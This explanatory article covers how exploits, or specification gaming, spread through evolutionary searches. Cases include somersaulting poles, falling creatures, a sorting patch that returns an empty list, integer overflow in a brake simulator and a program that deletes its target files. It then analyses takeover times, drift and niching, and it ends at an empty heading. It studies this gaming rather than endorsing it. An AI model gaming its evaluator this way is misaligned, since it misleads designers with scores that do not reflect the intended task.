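# How One Exploit Can Take Over an Evolutionary Search, and Whether Diversity Methods Help

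## Evolutionary search and the exploits it finds

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that solve problems by repeatedly selecting and altering candidate solutions. In each generation, the computer scores a population of candidates, makes altered copies of those that score well and discards most of the rest. Engineers have used these methods to design robot bodies, neural networks, lenses and computer programs, usually over hundreds or thousands of generations.

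An evolutionary search selects candidates only by their scores. A designer who wants a robot that walks, or a program that sorts a list, writes a procedure to score each candidate's performance, hoping that the candidates that do the job best will score highest. Sometimes a candidate that does not do the job at all gets the highest score. High scorers leave the most descendants, so its offspring can fill the population and displace every other line, including lines that were approaching a proper solution.

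A population can also lose its variety for a more ordinary reason, by settling too early on a mediocre candidate. Researchers have known about this problem for a long time and have developed many ways to keep populations varied. It is much less clear whether the same methods help against a flaw in the score.

### The loop

Peter Krcah, at Charles University in Prague, wanted to evolve simulated creatures that jump as high as possible. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of first-hand accounts, describes his experiment. He built on the virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved in 1994, which had bodies of connected blocks and a small neural network to drive the joints. In systems like these, the computer builds both the body and the network from a genome, a stored description that it can copy and alter.

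A run begins with a population of random genomes. The computer builds a creature from each one, places it in a simulated world with gravity and a floor, and lets it move for a while. Then the fitness function, the procedure that gives each candidate its score, turns what happened into a number. (Where the candidates are programs, people usually call this procedure the evaluator.)

The algorithm then selects parents, either by picking higher-scoring candidates with a higher probability or by breeding only from the best few. Selection pressure is how strongly this step favours the better scorers. Each offspring starts as a copy of a parent's genome, which mutation then changes at random, for example by lengthening a block, moving a joint or strengthening a connection between two neurons. Many algorithms also combine parts of two parents' genomes. Finally, the offspring replace some or all of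 the old population, and the loop starts over.

Most mutations are harmful, and the candidates that carry them soon disappear. Occasionally a mutation improves a candidate, which then leaves more copies. Some of those copies improve again, and scores rise.

The scale of these searches varies a lot. *Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) used a population of only 30 soft robots over 1,000 generations. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) used a population of 1,000 programs over 200 generations. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) evolved neural networks for 20,000 generations. In a run that long, nobody watches every candidate, and the designer mostly sees the scores.

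Krcah's first fitness function was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. It produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally it produced a tall tower that scored well without moving, because its centre of gravity was already high. As a rough estimate, if a 15 cm creature's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, a 7 cm jump raises it to about 14.5 cm. A motionless 30 cm column with evenly spread weight has its centre of gravity at 15 cm, so it scores higher.

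Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started out lowest, so a tower that stood still would gain nothing. The next runs produced some extremely tall creatures that scored nearly ten times better, but when Krcah looked at them, they were not jumping. Each had a few large blocks, rather like a head, on top of a long thin pole. At the start of the test it kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, and as the body somersaulted, the foot swung up into the air. The foot had started out as the lowest block, so its height counted as the score.

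### Exploits and where they come from

The somersaulting pole is an exploit, meaning a candidate that scores high through a flaw in the evaluation without doing the intended task. An intended solution is a candidate that does what the designer wanted, whatever its score, so the 7 cm jumpers were intended solutions, though weak ones.

A surprising solution is not always an exploit. Whether it is one depends on what the designer intended, which the fitness function captures only in part. Lehman and colleagues also describe digital organisms that had to follow a trail of nutrients but could not sense where it ended. The experimenters expected the best possible organism to overshoot by one step and incur a small penalty. In one run, however, an organism got a perfect score because it had evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution,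 which seems fair if the aim was to finish that trail. A designer who wanted a general trail follower might well call it an exploit, since a fixed step count works only on a trail of the right length.

In the simplest cases, the simulation works correctly but the designer has measured the wrong thing. Krcah's towers are one example, and the creatures from Sims's first attempts to evolve walking are another. Sims scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snakelike motions but got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, and falling turns that energy into speed. Some of the creatures added a somersault, which carried them a little further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse into a resting position before the clock started. On his project page, *Evolved Virtual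 Creatures*, he points visitors to a reel of outtakes with more "unexpected methods of cheating".

Evolutionary search can find exploits in software tests too. GenProg repairs faulty code by evolving patches and scores each patched program by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Lab tried it on a buggy sorting program, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The evolved patch made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it contained nothing out of order.

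Other exploits depend on a fault in the simulator. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of up to 1,000 small cubes, some stiff, some soft and some that swell and shrink like muscle. They scored each robot by how far its centre of mass travelled. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cubes. Robots then evolved with only a handful of cubes. During one long step, the lowest cubes could sink into the ground before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator corrected this by pushing them upward, which gave the robots free energy and let them vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The team responded by increasing the damping at ground contact, setting a minimum body size and changing the rule for the time step.

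Feldt evolved control programs for a brake that stops landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks a cable that runs to two drums, and the program decides how hard to brake the drums. In the version that Feldt published, the program sets a new pressure for every 10 metres of cable. It must stop the aircraft within 335 metres without overloading the cable, the airframe or the pilot, and it receives penalty points for each failure. Feldt expected a slow search, but according to Lehman and colleagues, programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These programs braked with enough force to break up a real aircraft. The number for the force grew too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a landing with no strain on the cable, the airframe or the pilot.

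Feldt's published experiment gives a sense of how hard the task is to solve without an exploit. Of 80 programs, each the best of its own run, the most reliable still failed 392 of 10,000 test landings. In the same publication, Feldt warned that the evaluation environment is a "single point of failure", since every candidate passes through it.

Scoring code can also have faults. In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files on disk. One program deleted those files when it ran. With nothing left to compare against, the test function gave a perfect score to that program and all of its peers. This case is unusual because the high scores spread through the population without inheritance.

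An exploit can also rest on an unintended regularity in the data. Ellefsen and colleagues were studying whether networks can learn new things without forgetting old ones. Their simulated animals had to learn from reward and punishment which items were food and which were poison. The experimenters reshuffled which items were edible every generation so that no network could inherit the answers. Some networks did very well despite having almost no connections and ignoring most of their sensory inputs. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network needed only to reverse whatever had happened last time. Ellefsen and colleagues removed this pattern, and in their published experiment each animal meets every item once a day in random order.

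These anecdotes don't show how often evolutionary runs end in an exploit. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose the 32 that made the best collection, which they call "greatest hits". A run in which the fitness function worked as planned would not have made a good story, so the collection leaves such runs out. Lehman and colleagues think a gap between what experimenters meant to select and what they did select is probably the most common way the method surprises people, but they leave a proper survey to future work. The ordinary literature undercounts exploits, because researchers usually repair the flaw and publish the experiment that worked. The paper by Cheney and colleagues, for example, describes robots that inch and gallop but does not mention the vibrating ones.

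### Why the exploit often comes first

Lehman and colleagues remark that a loophole is often functionally simpler than the behaviour the designer wanted. The case that best explains this involved no cheating. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small robots with two wheels and two light sensors, and rewarded them for reaching a light. In the textbook design for this task, each sensor drives the opposite wheel, and the robot steers smoothly toward the source. Many of the evolved robots instead spun their way to the light in loops. Watson and Ficici found that a very large share of the possible genomes produce spinning, while only a tiny share produce the textbook design, which needs a delicate balance between the connections. A search that starts from random genomes is therefore far more likely to find spinning. Spinning also kept working at high motor speeds and despite small differences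 between the robots.

The same reasoning applies to exploits such as falling over. Countless tall bodies will fall, but a body that jumps needs legs of suitable proportions and a network that fires the joints in the right order, and having only half of that arrangement may not raise its score at all. Falling also improves in small steps, because a slightly taller body starts with slightly more energy. Almost any mutation that adds height therefore raises the body's score on Sims's measure of ground speed, and the next one raises it again.

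Ellefsen's alternating networks show the effect in another form. To learn which foods are poisonous, a network must take the item's identity as input, store an association and change it in response to a reward. A network that just flips the last result needs very little structure.

An exploit can also be small and well hidden. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the video game Q*bert that finished the first level by one particular sequence of moves, after which the game failed to go on to the next level and kept awarding points. Even people who had developed the original game did not know of this bug after decades of play. A long run may still find such a flaw because it makes a great many attempts, and the designer does not know how many flaws there are.

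### Genetic, structural and behavioural diversity

A population needs differences between its members to find anything new. Feldt describes how a run "converges", meaning that the programs come to look and behave the same, sometimes before a good solution has turned up. Losing the differences that further search would need is usually called premature convergence, or diversity collapse. A population can lose one kind of difference while keeping another.

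Genetic diversity is difference between genomes. Structural diversity is difference between the bodies, network layouts or program texts that the genomes produce. Behavioural diversity is difference in what the candidates do. Feldt treats genetic and structural diversity as one thing, which is reasonable for evolved programs, where the genome is nearly the same thing as the program. For creatures that grow from a genome, different genomes don't guarantee different bodies. The genome of a soft robot, for example, is a small network that takes the coordinates of a point in space and returns the material to put there, and two quite different networks can produce the same body.

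Program evolution is the clearest case of variation that doesn't affect behaviour. Early researchers found that their programs kept growing over the generations and filled up with code that could be deleted without changing what the programs did. This junk helps offspring work as well as their parents, because a random change to a program that is mostly junk will probably hit the junk. A population of such programs can contain thousands of different programs that all do the same thing. It is also harder to improve, because random changes rarely alter behaviour.

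Programs with very different code can still fail on many of the same cases. Feldt's ten best brake programs ranged from 38 to 185 elements, yet they tended to fail on the same landings. The correlation between failures was at least about 0.55 for every pair among the ten (1 would mean failing on exactly the same landings), while the lowest for any pair among all 80 programs was about -0.21. Part of this similarity comes from the task, since some landings are hard for any controller. The programs also came from separate runs, so they aren't evidence of how a single population collapses.

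Conversely, robots with the same body can evolve different behaviors. Watson and Ficici's light-seeking robots all had the same wheels and sensors, and only the strengths of the connections between the sensors and wheels evolved. Some robots backed into the light, and others spun.

Suppose the descendants of one somersaulting pole have filled Krcah's population. Some have round clusters of blocks for a head and others have flat ones, the poles vary in length, and mutation has introduced hundreds of small differences across the genomes. The population would look diverse by a count of distinct genomes, and might also look diverse by a comparison of body shapes, even though every creature falls over instead of jumping.

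### Exploits and deceptive local optima

A population can get stuck even when the score has no flaw. Cheney and colleagues observed that their runs made large gains early on, while still exploring different ways of moving, and then settled on one gait and slowly refined it. This does no harm if the gait is good. But if a much better gait exists and can be reached only through clumsy intermediate forms, the population has reached a deceptive local optimum, a dead end that attracts search but scores below the intended solution.

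During a run, this looks much like a takeover by an exploit. In both cases, one type of candidate fills the population, variety disappears, and progress toward the task stops. But the two situations call for different remedies, and a few invented scores for a jumping contest illustrate why.

| Candidate | What it does | Invented score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff-legged hopper | Makes small hops; small changes only make it worse | 10 | Deceptive local optimum |
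| Creature with half a spring leg | Stumbles | 4 | Step on the way to the jumper |
| Spring-legged jumper | Jumps high | 25 | Intended solution |
| Somersaulting pole | Falls head first and swings its foot up | 70 | Exploit |

We can ignore the pole for now. The population consists of hoppers that score 10. A jumper would score 25, but its ancestors must pass through a stage with half a spring leg, where they score 4 and leave no offspring. The population therefore needs a method that lets these stumblers live for a few generations. Once a jumper appears, ordinary selection favours it without further help, because the score is misleading only at the intermediate stage and correctly ranks the jumper above the hoppers.

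Such crossings do occur. Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida, a platform on which small programs copy themselves and compete, to study how a demanding function evolves. The function, which tests whether two 32-bit numbers are equal, appeared in about half of their populations. In several of the successful lines, some earlier mutations lowered fitness, in two cases by half, before a later mutation completed the function. That last mutation was beneficial, so selection favored preserving the function.

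With the pole back in the search, the method that protected the stumblers may again produce a jumper that scores 25, but the pole scores 70. If both are present and compete on score, the pole leaves more offspring. Even if the jumper appears first and makes up the whole population for a hundred generations, the first pole to appear will still beat it. Deleting the poles by hand helps only until mutation produces another one, which the same flaw will reward. A method that explores more of the possible creatures is more likely to find the jumper, but also more likely to find the pole.

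Escaping a deceptive local optimum leads to a higher score, but escaping a high-scoring exploit leads to a lower one. A method that preserves variety can retain the jumper even when an exploit scores higher, which may be very useful if the designer looks through the retained designs and recognises it, but choosing the top scorer will still select the pole.

Real exploits have produced gaps as large as the one in the table. Krcah's poles scored nearly ten times as high as the earlier creatures. In Q*bert, the exploit raised the best score from around 24,000 to nearly a million, which no amount of skill at playing the game properly could have matched.

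An exploit does not always score highest, however. If the pole in the table scored 15, it would be another dead end below the jumper, and everything that helps against hoppers would also help against poles. An exploit can also tie with the intended solution, particularly where the score has a maximum. The sorting program that returned an empty list passed all the tests for order, and a correct repair would have passed them too. Selection does not favor either of two candidates with equal scores, so the one that appears first has the advantage because it has had time to multiply, and that is often the simpler one.

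When the exploit scores higher than the intended solution, the intended solution survives for only a limited time in an ordinary population. How long depends on the takeover time, which is the number of generations that selection alone needs to fill the population with copies of its best member.

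## How one high scorer takes over a population

Takeover time is easiest to calculate for tournament selection, a common way of picking parents. The computer draws a few candidates at random, copies the one with the highest score into the next generation, and repeats this until that generation is full. In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, Goldberg and Deb (1991) calculated how fast a single copy of the best candidate spreads through a population when selection is the only process at work, so that offspring are exact copies of their parents.

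Say that the best type makes up a share P of the population and that each tournament has s entrants. Another type can win only if all s entrants belong to other types, which has a probability of (1 − P)^s. The best type wins all the remaining tournaments, so its expected share in the next generation is

P′ = 1 − (1 − P)^s

Suppose one somersaulting pole appears among 99 spring-legged jumpers, and the tournaments are between pairs. The pole beats any jumper it meets, and each candidate enters two of the 100 tournaments on average, so the poles' share of the population almost doubles each generation at first. It rises from 1% to 1.99% (1 − 0.99²) after one generation, then to 3.9%, 7.7%, 14.9% and 27.5%. Poles make up 47% of the population after six generations and 99.4% after nine, which leaves fewer than one jumper on average.

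The general formula comes from tracking the jumpers' share of the population instead of the poles'. Each generation raises that share to the power s, so after t generations it is (1 − 1/n)^(s^t) in a population of n. Takeover is practically complete when the share falls to 1/n, which is one remaining jumper. Solving for t gives Goldberg and Deb's approximation, (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s, which is 8.8 generations for the poles.

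In truncation selection, the computer ranks the candidates and breeds only from the best few. If μ of λ candidates become parents, each leaves λ/μ copies, and the best type multiplies by that factor every generation until it fills the population. This takes ln λ / ln(λ/μ) generations. *Evolutionary Computing* (Eiben and Smith, 2014), a set of lecture slides adapted from their textbook, credits this formula to Goldberg and Deb, although their 1991 comparison does not cover truncation.

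Goldberg and Deb analyze proportional selection, in which a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is its score divided by the sum of all scores. For a population whose scores are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, they get a takeover time of about n ln n − 1 generations.

| Selection method | Takeover time, 100 candidates | Takeover time, 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Tournaments of two | 8.8 generations | 16.5 generations |
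| Tournaments of eight | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Truncation, best half breeds | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| Truncation, best tenth breeds | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Proportional, evenly spread scores | about 460 | about 92,000 |

Researchers measure selection pressure by takeover time, since a shorter time means selection favours the best candidates more strongly. With tournaments or truncation, a larger population offers little protection, because a hundred times as many candidates only about doubles the takeover time. In a population of 30, the size Cheney's team used for its soft robots, pairwise tournaments would complete a takeover in about seven generations. A designer who looked at the robots every 50 generations could easily miss the takeover.

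Goldberg and Deb suggest treating these times as a rough guide to how long a search can run before mutation becomes the main source of anything new. The times don't predict how long a search needs to solve its task.

### When the size of the lead matters

The tournament formula contains no scores because a tournament uses only the order of its entrants. The same is true of truncation. The pole in the earlier example scored 70 against the jumper's 25, but it would spread just as fast with a score of 25.01. Under either method, subtracting a penalty from an exploit's score therefore has no effect unless it lowers that score below the intended solution's.

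Under proportional selection, the size of the lead does matter. In a population with only two types, let r be the better type's score divided by the other's, and let P be the better type's share of the population. Its odds, P/(1 − P), multiply by r each generation. For the better type to grow from 1% of the population to 99%, its odds must rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. That takes ln 9,801 / ln r generations.

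With a 5.4% lead, the better type needs about 175 generations to take over the population, and with a 50% lead it needs 23. The pole scores 2.8 times as much as the jumper and needs nine generations, about the same as in pairwise tournaments. A tenfold lead, roughly what Krcah's towers had over his earlier creatures, reduces this to four.

If scores have no upper limit, an exploit can take over without even that delay. If one candidate exploits a bug to score a million while the other 99 score 100 each, it holds 99% of the total score and supplies about 99% of the parents for the next generation. Capping scores therefore slows an exploit's spread under proportional selection, but in tournaments a cap helps only if the intended solution can reach it too. Several systems that evolve programs with language models also choose parents with probabilities that depend on the score.

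The evenly spread population in the table takes so long because other candidates score almost as well as the best one. The best candidate leads the second best by only about 1%, and its lead over the average shrinks as the weak candidates disappear. Raising every score to a high power widens the relative gaps. Goldberg and Deb's formula gives a takeover time about a tenth as long when each score is raised to the tenth power. They think this helps explain why people who wanted faster convergence had adopted such scaling.

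Under proportional selection, the speed at which an exploit spreads also depends on where the scale starts. Few designers would consider this when adding a constant bonus, but giving everyone 1,000 extra points slows the spread. The pole still leads the jumper by 45 points, but the ratio of their scores falls from 2.8 to 1.04, and the pole takes 214 generations instead of nine to go from 1% to 99% of the population.

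### Drift and the loss of the best

The tournament formula gives the average outcome, but a candidate that exists in only one copy can easily be lost by chance. With 100 candidates and pairwise tournaments, a new pole has about a 13% chance of not being drawn for any tournament in its first generation. Including losses over the next few generations, while its copies are still rare, roughly one new pole in five dies out.

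The best candidate is more likely to be lost in some steady-state algorithms, which replace one candidate at a time instead of a whole generation. Smith and Vavak modelled several of these in *Replacement Strategies in Steady State Genetic Algorithms*, using only selection and exact copying. In one version, the winner of a pairwise tournament was copied over a randomly chosen member of the population. The only copy of the best candidate was lost in 49% of runs, regardless of population size. In *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules*, Rudolph derived the exact probability that the best candidate takes over. It is (n + 1)/(2n) for a population of size n, or just over half. A rare best type gains a copy about twice as often as it loses one, so a single copy dies out about half the time. Population size makes almost no difference because the outcome is mostly settled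 while there are only a few copies.

The usual remedy is elitism, always keeping at least one copy of the best candidate found so far. When Smith and Vavak added this rule, takeover became certain. If the best scorer is an exploit, elitism preserves it. Leaving elitism out doesn't protect the jumpers for long, because mutation can produce another pole, and in the generational example each new pole has about a four in five chance of spreading.

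Which candidate an algorithm removes can matter as much as which parents it picks. In Smith and Vavak's populations of 100, always replacing the worst member made complete takeover 99% likely after 490 new candidates. Replacing a random member, with the best protected, took 1,702. Replacing the worst can create strong selection pressure even when parents are picked at random. In their tests, this combination led to takeover about as fast as using tournaments to choose both the parents and the member to remove.

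A population can also lose its variety when selection favours no candidate. If the computer draws 100 parents at random from 100 candidates, it picks some several times and misses about 37, whose lineages end in that generation. If this repeats, the whole population eventually descends from one of the original candidates. Biologists call this genetic drift.

Pairwise tournaments raise the number of lineages lost in the first generation only to about 43, so luck accounts for most of that loss. *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes* reports that tournaments eliminate many more candidates than Blickle and Thiele had estimated.

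Rogers and Prügel-Bennett (1999), in *Genetic Drift in Genetic Algorithm Selection Schemes*, isolated drift by making selection ignore the scores, then calculated how quickly the scores still became alike. In a population of n, the variance of the scores shrinks on average by a fraction 1/n per generation, so in a population of 100 it halves in about 69 generations. In steady-state algorithms that replace random members, it shrinks twice as fast and halves in about 35 generations. They then added weak selection and tested populations of 50 on the toy task of filling a string of 96 bits with ones. The steady-state version ran out of variation first and ended with the lowest average score.

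*Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) defines "noise takeover time" as the number of generations until a population with equal scores becomes uniform. When parents are drawn at random, this averages about twice the population size, or 200 generations for 100 candidates. Some ways of drawing parents avoid drift almost entirely. For example, stochastic universal sampling spaces its draws evenly, so every candidate gets exactly one copy when all scores are equal.

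Drift is slow compared with a nine-generation takeover, but it decides which of two lineages fills the population when their scores are equal. Each lineage's chance of eventually taking over is its current share of the population. If 100 programs all pass every test, but 90 of them return an empty list and only ten actually sort, the sorters have a one in ten chance of taking over.

### What mutation changes

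Offspring are rarely exact copies of their parents, so Goldberg and Deb multiply the growth from selection by the fraction of offspring that keep the useful trait. In pairwise tournaments, a rare best type can at most double each generation. If mutation breaks the exploit in 30% of its offspring, the exploit grows by a factor of at most 1.4. If mutation breaks it in more than half of them, the exploit can't spread.

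Many exploits are hard for mutation to break. A tall body with one block moved still falls over, so nearly all of its offspring inherit the high score. A precisely timed jump is much easier to spoil, so mutation may slow the spread of the intended solution more than that of the exploit.

Mutation also leaves some variety after a takeover, but that variety does little to help the search. If mutation breaks one offspring in ten, a population selected by pairwise tournaments settles at about 89% working poles. The other 11% are mostly damaged poles descended from the same ancestor as the working ones, and the jumpers still disappear.

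In principle, mutation could produce the jumpers again. Goldberg and Deb note that the wait is reasonable for a simple lost feature but grows exponentially with the number of parts that must appear together. If mutation sets any one part correctly in one offspring out of 1,000, a population of 100 would recover a single missing part in about ten generations. Recovering three parts that are useful only together would take about ten million generations.

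Some of those parts might help on their own, which would make the wait much shorter. After a takeover, though, an intermediate form has to compete with poles that score 70. Before the takeover, the creature with half a spring leg, which scored 4 in the earlier example, had to survive among hoppers that scored 10. The old lineage accumulated its parts while the competition was weaker, so evolving it again can take far longer than the few generations in which it disappeared.

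### Well-mixed and structured populations

All the calculations so far are for a well-mixed population, where any candidate can compete with any other. In a spatially structured population, each candidate has a fixed place, for instance on a ring or a grid, and competes only with its neighbours. So a pole at one end of a grid has no immediate effect on a jumper at the other end.

Rudolph's *On Takeover Times in Spatially Structured Populations* treats these arrangements as networks and assumes that a worse candidate never replaces a better one. A new best type can spread only one link per generation, so takeover takes at least as many generations as there are links to the farthest candidate, or 50 on a ring of 100. If the candidate at each edge of the spreading block of copies adopts the best type with probability p each generation, takeover on a ring of n candidates takes about n/(2p) generations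 on average. For pairwise tournaments among a candidate and its two neighbours, p is 5/9, so a ring of 100 needs about 90 generations, ten times as long as the well-mixed population.

A pole spreads slowly on the ring because it can only expand at the edges of the stretch it already occupies. It gains at most two places per generation, however many copies it has, whereas in a well-mixed population every copy can compete for any place.

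Other shapes delay takeover much less. On a 10 by 10 grid with joined edges and eight neighbours for each place, no candidate is more than five steps from any other, so the minimum takeover time is only five generations. On a 100 by 100 grid the minimum is 50 generations, compared with about 16 for pairwise tournaments in a well-mixed population of 10,000. Rudolph conjectured that the longest distance in the network affects takeover time more than the selection method does, and left this for later work.

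During the delay, distant parts of the population keep evolving on their own. In his paper on non-generational selection, Rudolph favours, as a rule of thumb, methods that keep the best candidate but spread it slowly, because the search can then test more candidates that differ from it. This makes sense when the best candidate so far is a mediocre hopper, because a jumper may appear somewhere before the hoppers arrive. If a pole outscores every jumper, slow spreading only postpones the takeover, since the pole eventually reaches every place on any connected network. Islands that seldom exchange members can lengthen the delay further.

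The spread does not usually start slowly. In *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure*, Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues (2021) proved that on a test problem with two equally high peaks, one side takes over soon after the run begins, long before the search has climbed either peak.

### How one program made every score perfect

The exploits described so far had to leave descendants to spread. The GenProg program that deleted the target files ruined the search without leaving any, because every other program then got a perfect score too. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a keynote talk by one of GenProg's developers, adds that GenProg was repairing programs in binary or assembly form and that the program that deleted the files output nothing.

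According to Lehman and colleagues, perfect scores suddenly appeared after several generations. The researchers inspected the programs by hand and found them still plainly broken.

Selection could then no longer favor any program, because all the scores were equal. A tournament between two perfect scorers picks a winner at random, so the population changes only by mutation and drift. A program close to a real repair has no advantage over one that outputs nothing, and mutations that damage it don't lower its score. If a population of 100 started from 100 separate lineages, random draws would end about 37 of them in the first generation, just as they do when scores are equal without an exploit.

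A designer who finds a pole can delete it and its descendants, and the remaining jumpers can go on competing. In the GenProg case, deleting the offending program would change nothing until someone also restored the files. Spatial structure wouldn't help either, because all the candidates share the same disk, however far apart they are on a grid. Weimer lists other programs that caused damage through the machine they shared with the search, including some that used up memory until the operating system shut down GenProg itself.

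### Measuring collapse

Several measures taken from a run's records can show that variety is disappearing, but none of them can show whether an exploit is the cause. If the first good jumper spreads through a population of hoppers, every measure changes just as it would if an exploit such as the pole were spreading. The designer can therefore use a warning only to decide when to inspect the population.

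The simplest measure is the largest lineage's share of the population. The computer labels each candidate in some starting generation, passes the labels on to offspring, and calculates the percentage of the population with the most common label. This tracks a takeover directly, but it doesn't show how the rest of the population is divided. If one lineage holds 90 of 100 places, the measure is 90% whether the other ten places belong to one rival lineage or to ten.

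Entropy takes all the groups into account. It is the sum of −p ln p over the groups, where p is each group's share of the population, and raising e to the entropy gives the effective number of groups. A hundred equal lineages count as 100. Two lineages with 90% and 10% count as 1.4, while one with 90% and ten with 1% each count as 1.7. Entropy doesn't measure how different the groups are, so two nearly identical kinds of pole count as much as a pole and a jumper. It also depends on how groups are labeled, and if every distinct genome has its own label, a population full of slightly different poles gets the highest possible value.

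Pairwise distance does take the size of the differences into account. The computer compares the candidates two at a time and averages the results. *On the Influence of Selection Schemes on the Genetic Diversity* tracks similarities of this kind through a run, both within a population and between populations. How useful the average is depends on how distance is defined. For example, comparing program texts mostly measures junk code if the programs contain a lot of it. An average can also hide whether a rare type of candidate survives. Among 99 poles and one jumper, only 2% of the pairs include the jumper, so losing it barely changes the average.

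The spread of scores, which Rogers and Prügel-Bennett used to study drift, is easy to record and would have revealed the GenProg collapse immediately, when a count of lineages would have shown nothing unusual. But scores can still vary widely after one exploit has taken over, as in a population of poles of many different heights.

Ancestry records show how long ago the population's most recent common ancestor lived. In a population of 100 without recombination, that ancestor would have lived about 200 generations ago on average under drift alone, so a common ancestor from nine generations ago suggests strong selection. The date does not show how much the descendants have changed since then, and a population with an old common ancestor may consist entirely of candidates that do the same thing. With recombination, the records are harder to interpret. When every offspring has two parents, one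 candidate can become an ancestor of the entire population within about seven generations while contributing very little to anyone's genome, so the records have to track pieces of the genome instead of whole candidates.

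## Niching, crowding and islands

A pole takes over a population because it can displace any jumper it competes with. Niching methods limit competition to similar candidates, so several groups can survive. Some lower the scores of candidates that have many near neighbours, while others restrict which candidates a newcomer can replace. Island models also restrict competition by place, and age layers restrict it by age.

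Such a method could help against an exploit by keeping jumpers in the population until the run ends, or by leading the search to report a jumper as its best result. The second is much harder, because a search normally reports its top scorer, however many jumpers are in the population.

### Fitness sharing

Fitness sharing divides a candidate's score by roughly the number of candidates that resemble it. The algorithm measures the distance d between every two candidates, for example by counting the differences between their genomes, and then calculates

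shared score of x = f(x) / Σ sh(x, y), where sh(x, y) = max(0, 1 − d(x, y)/σ)

Here f(x) is the original score, σ is a radius that the designer sets, and the sum runs over the whole population, including x itself. An identical copy adds 1 to the sum, a candidate σ/2 away adds 0.5, and a candidate σ or more away adds nothing. The algorithm then selects candidates by their shared scores.

Suppose that every pole is more than one radius from every jumper, and that the members of each group are identical. In a population of 50 poles and 50 jumpers, each pole has a shared score of 70/50 = 1.4 and each jumper has 25/50 = 0.5, so the poles increase and their shared scores fall. The groups balance when a pole and a jumper have equal shared scores, which happens when the group sizes are in proportion to the original scores, at about 74 poles and 26 jumpers.

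| Scores of exploit and intended solution | Places out of 100 | Chance of losing the intended solution, per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 95.6 and 90.7 | 51 and 49 | Negligible |
| 70 and 25 | 74 and 26 | Negligible |
| Ten to one, as with Krcah's towers | 91 and 9 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 1,000,000 and 24,000, roughly as in Q*bert | 98 and 2 | 1 in 11 |
| 10,000,000,000 and 2.6 | 100 and 0 | Almost certain |

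The last column assumes proportional selection with independent draws. A group's shared scores add up to its original score regardless of its size, so its expected number of offspring stays the same across generations. If the exploit scores ten times as much as the intended solution, each draw misses the intended solution with probability 10/11, and all 100 draws miss it with probability (10/11)^100. If the exploit scores ten billion and the intended solution scores 2.6, the intended solution's expected number of offspring is 0.000000026.

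Drawing parents less randomly makes such accidents rarer. *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited* (Sareni and Krähenbühl, 1998) compared three ways of drawing parents on test functions with five peaks. Stochastic universal sampling, which uses evenly spaced draws, kept the niches closest to their ideal sizes, while tournaments did not produce stable groups.

Sareni and Krähenbühl consider the radius the method's main weakness, because setting it requires knowing how far apart the good solutions are. If the radius is too large, jumpers and poles overlap, and each jumper also has to share its score with the poles. A lone jumper among N poles then has a shared score of about 25/(N × sh), where sh is the overlap, against about 70/N for a pole. Jumpers can therefore increase only if sh is below 25/70, or 0.36. This is Deb and Goldberg's condition for coexistence, which *Supplemental information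 for Ecological Theory Provides Insights into Evolutionary Computation* proves equivalent to a criterion that ecologists use for competing species. An overlap of 0.2 satisfies it, but the balance shifts from 74 poles and 26 jumpers to about 86 and 14. Horn (1997), in *The Nature of Niching*, likewise found that sharing gradually becomes less able to maintain both solutions as overlap and differences in score grow.

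A radius that is too small can instead split the poles into several niches. If it separates ten kinds of pole, for instance by length, each kind gets a full niche worth 70. The jumpers' share of the total is then 25/725, which leaves them about three places.

Designers sometimes raise scores to a power before sharing so that peaks stand out more. Using the fourth power increases the pole's lead from a factor of 2.8 to about 61 and leaves the jumpers with one or two places.

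NEAT, which evolves the connections of neural networks and their strengths, uses a form of fitness sharing with explicit species. It groups networks by comparing their genomes, based on how many genes only one network has and how much the connection strengths differ in the genes they share. It then divides each network's score by the size of its species, so each species receives offspring in proportion to its average score. This gives new structures time to improve among similar networks, but a species that exploits a flaw for ten billion points still receives nearly all the offspring. Different species may also behave alike, because NEAT separates them by structure.

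### Clearing and crowding

Clearing lets only the best candidate in each niche keep its score. The algorithm sorts the population by score, takes the top candidate and sets the scores of all others within the radius to zero. It then works down the list, doing the same for each candidate that still has a score. The designer can also let the best few candidates in each niche keep their scores.

Crowding limits which members an offspring can replace, without changing any scores. In the original version, an offspring replaces the most similar member of a small random sample. If the sample contains nothing similar, the offspring replaces a member of another niche. Deterministic crowding avoids this by making offspring compete with their parents. When there are two parents, each child competes with the one it resembles more. A child with only one parent replaces that parent if it scores at least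 as well, so every lineage keeps its own place in the population.

Restricted tournament selection goes back to random samples. It compares the offspring with the most similar of w randomly drawn members and replaces that member only if the offspring scores at least as well. Probabilistic crowding makes the contest between parent and child partly random. If the parent scores 80 and the child 79, the child survives with probability 79/159, or just under half. This randomness is meant to reduce selection pressure so that low-scoring niches last longer.

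### TwoMax, a test with two equal peaks

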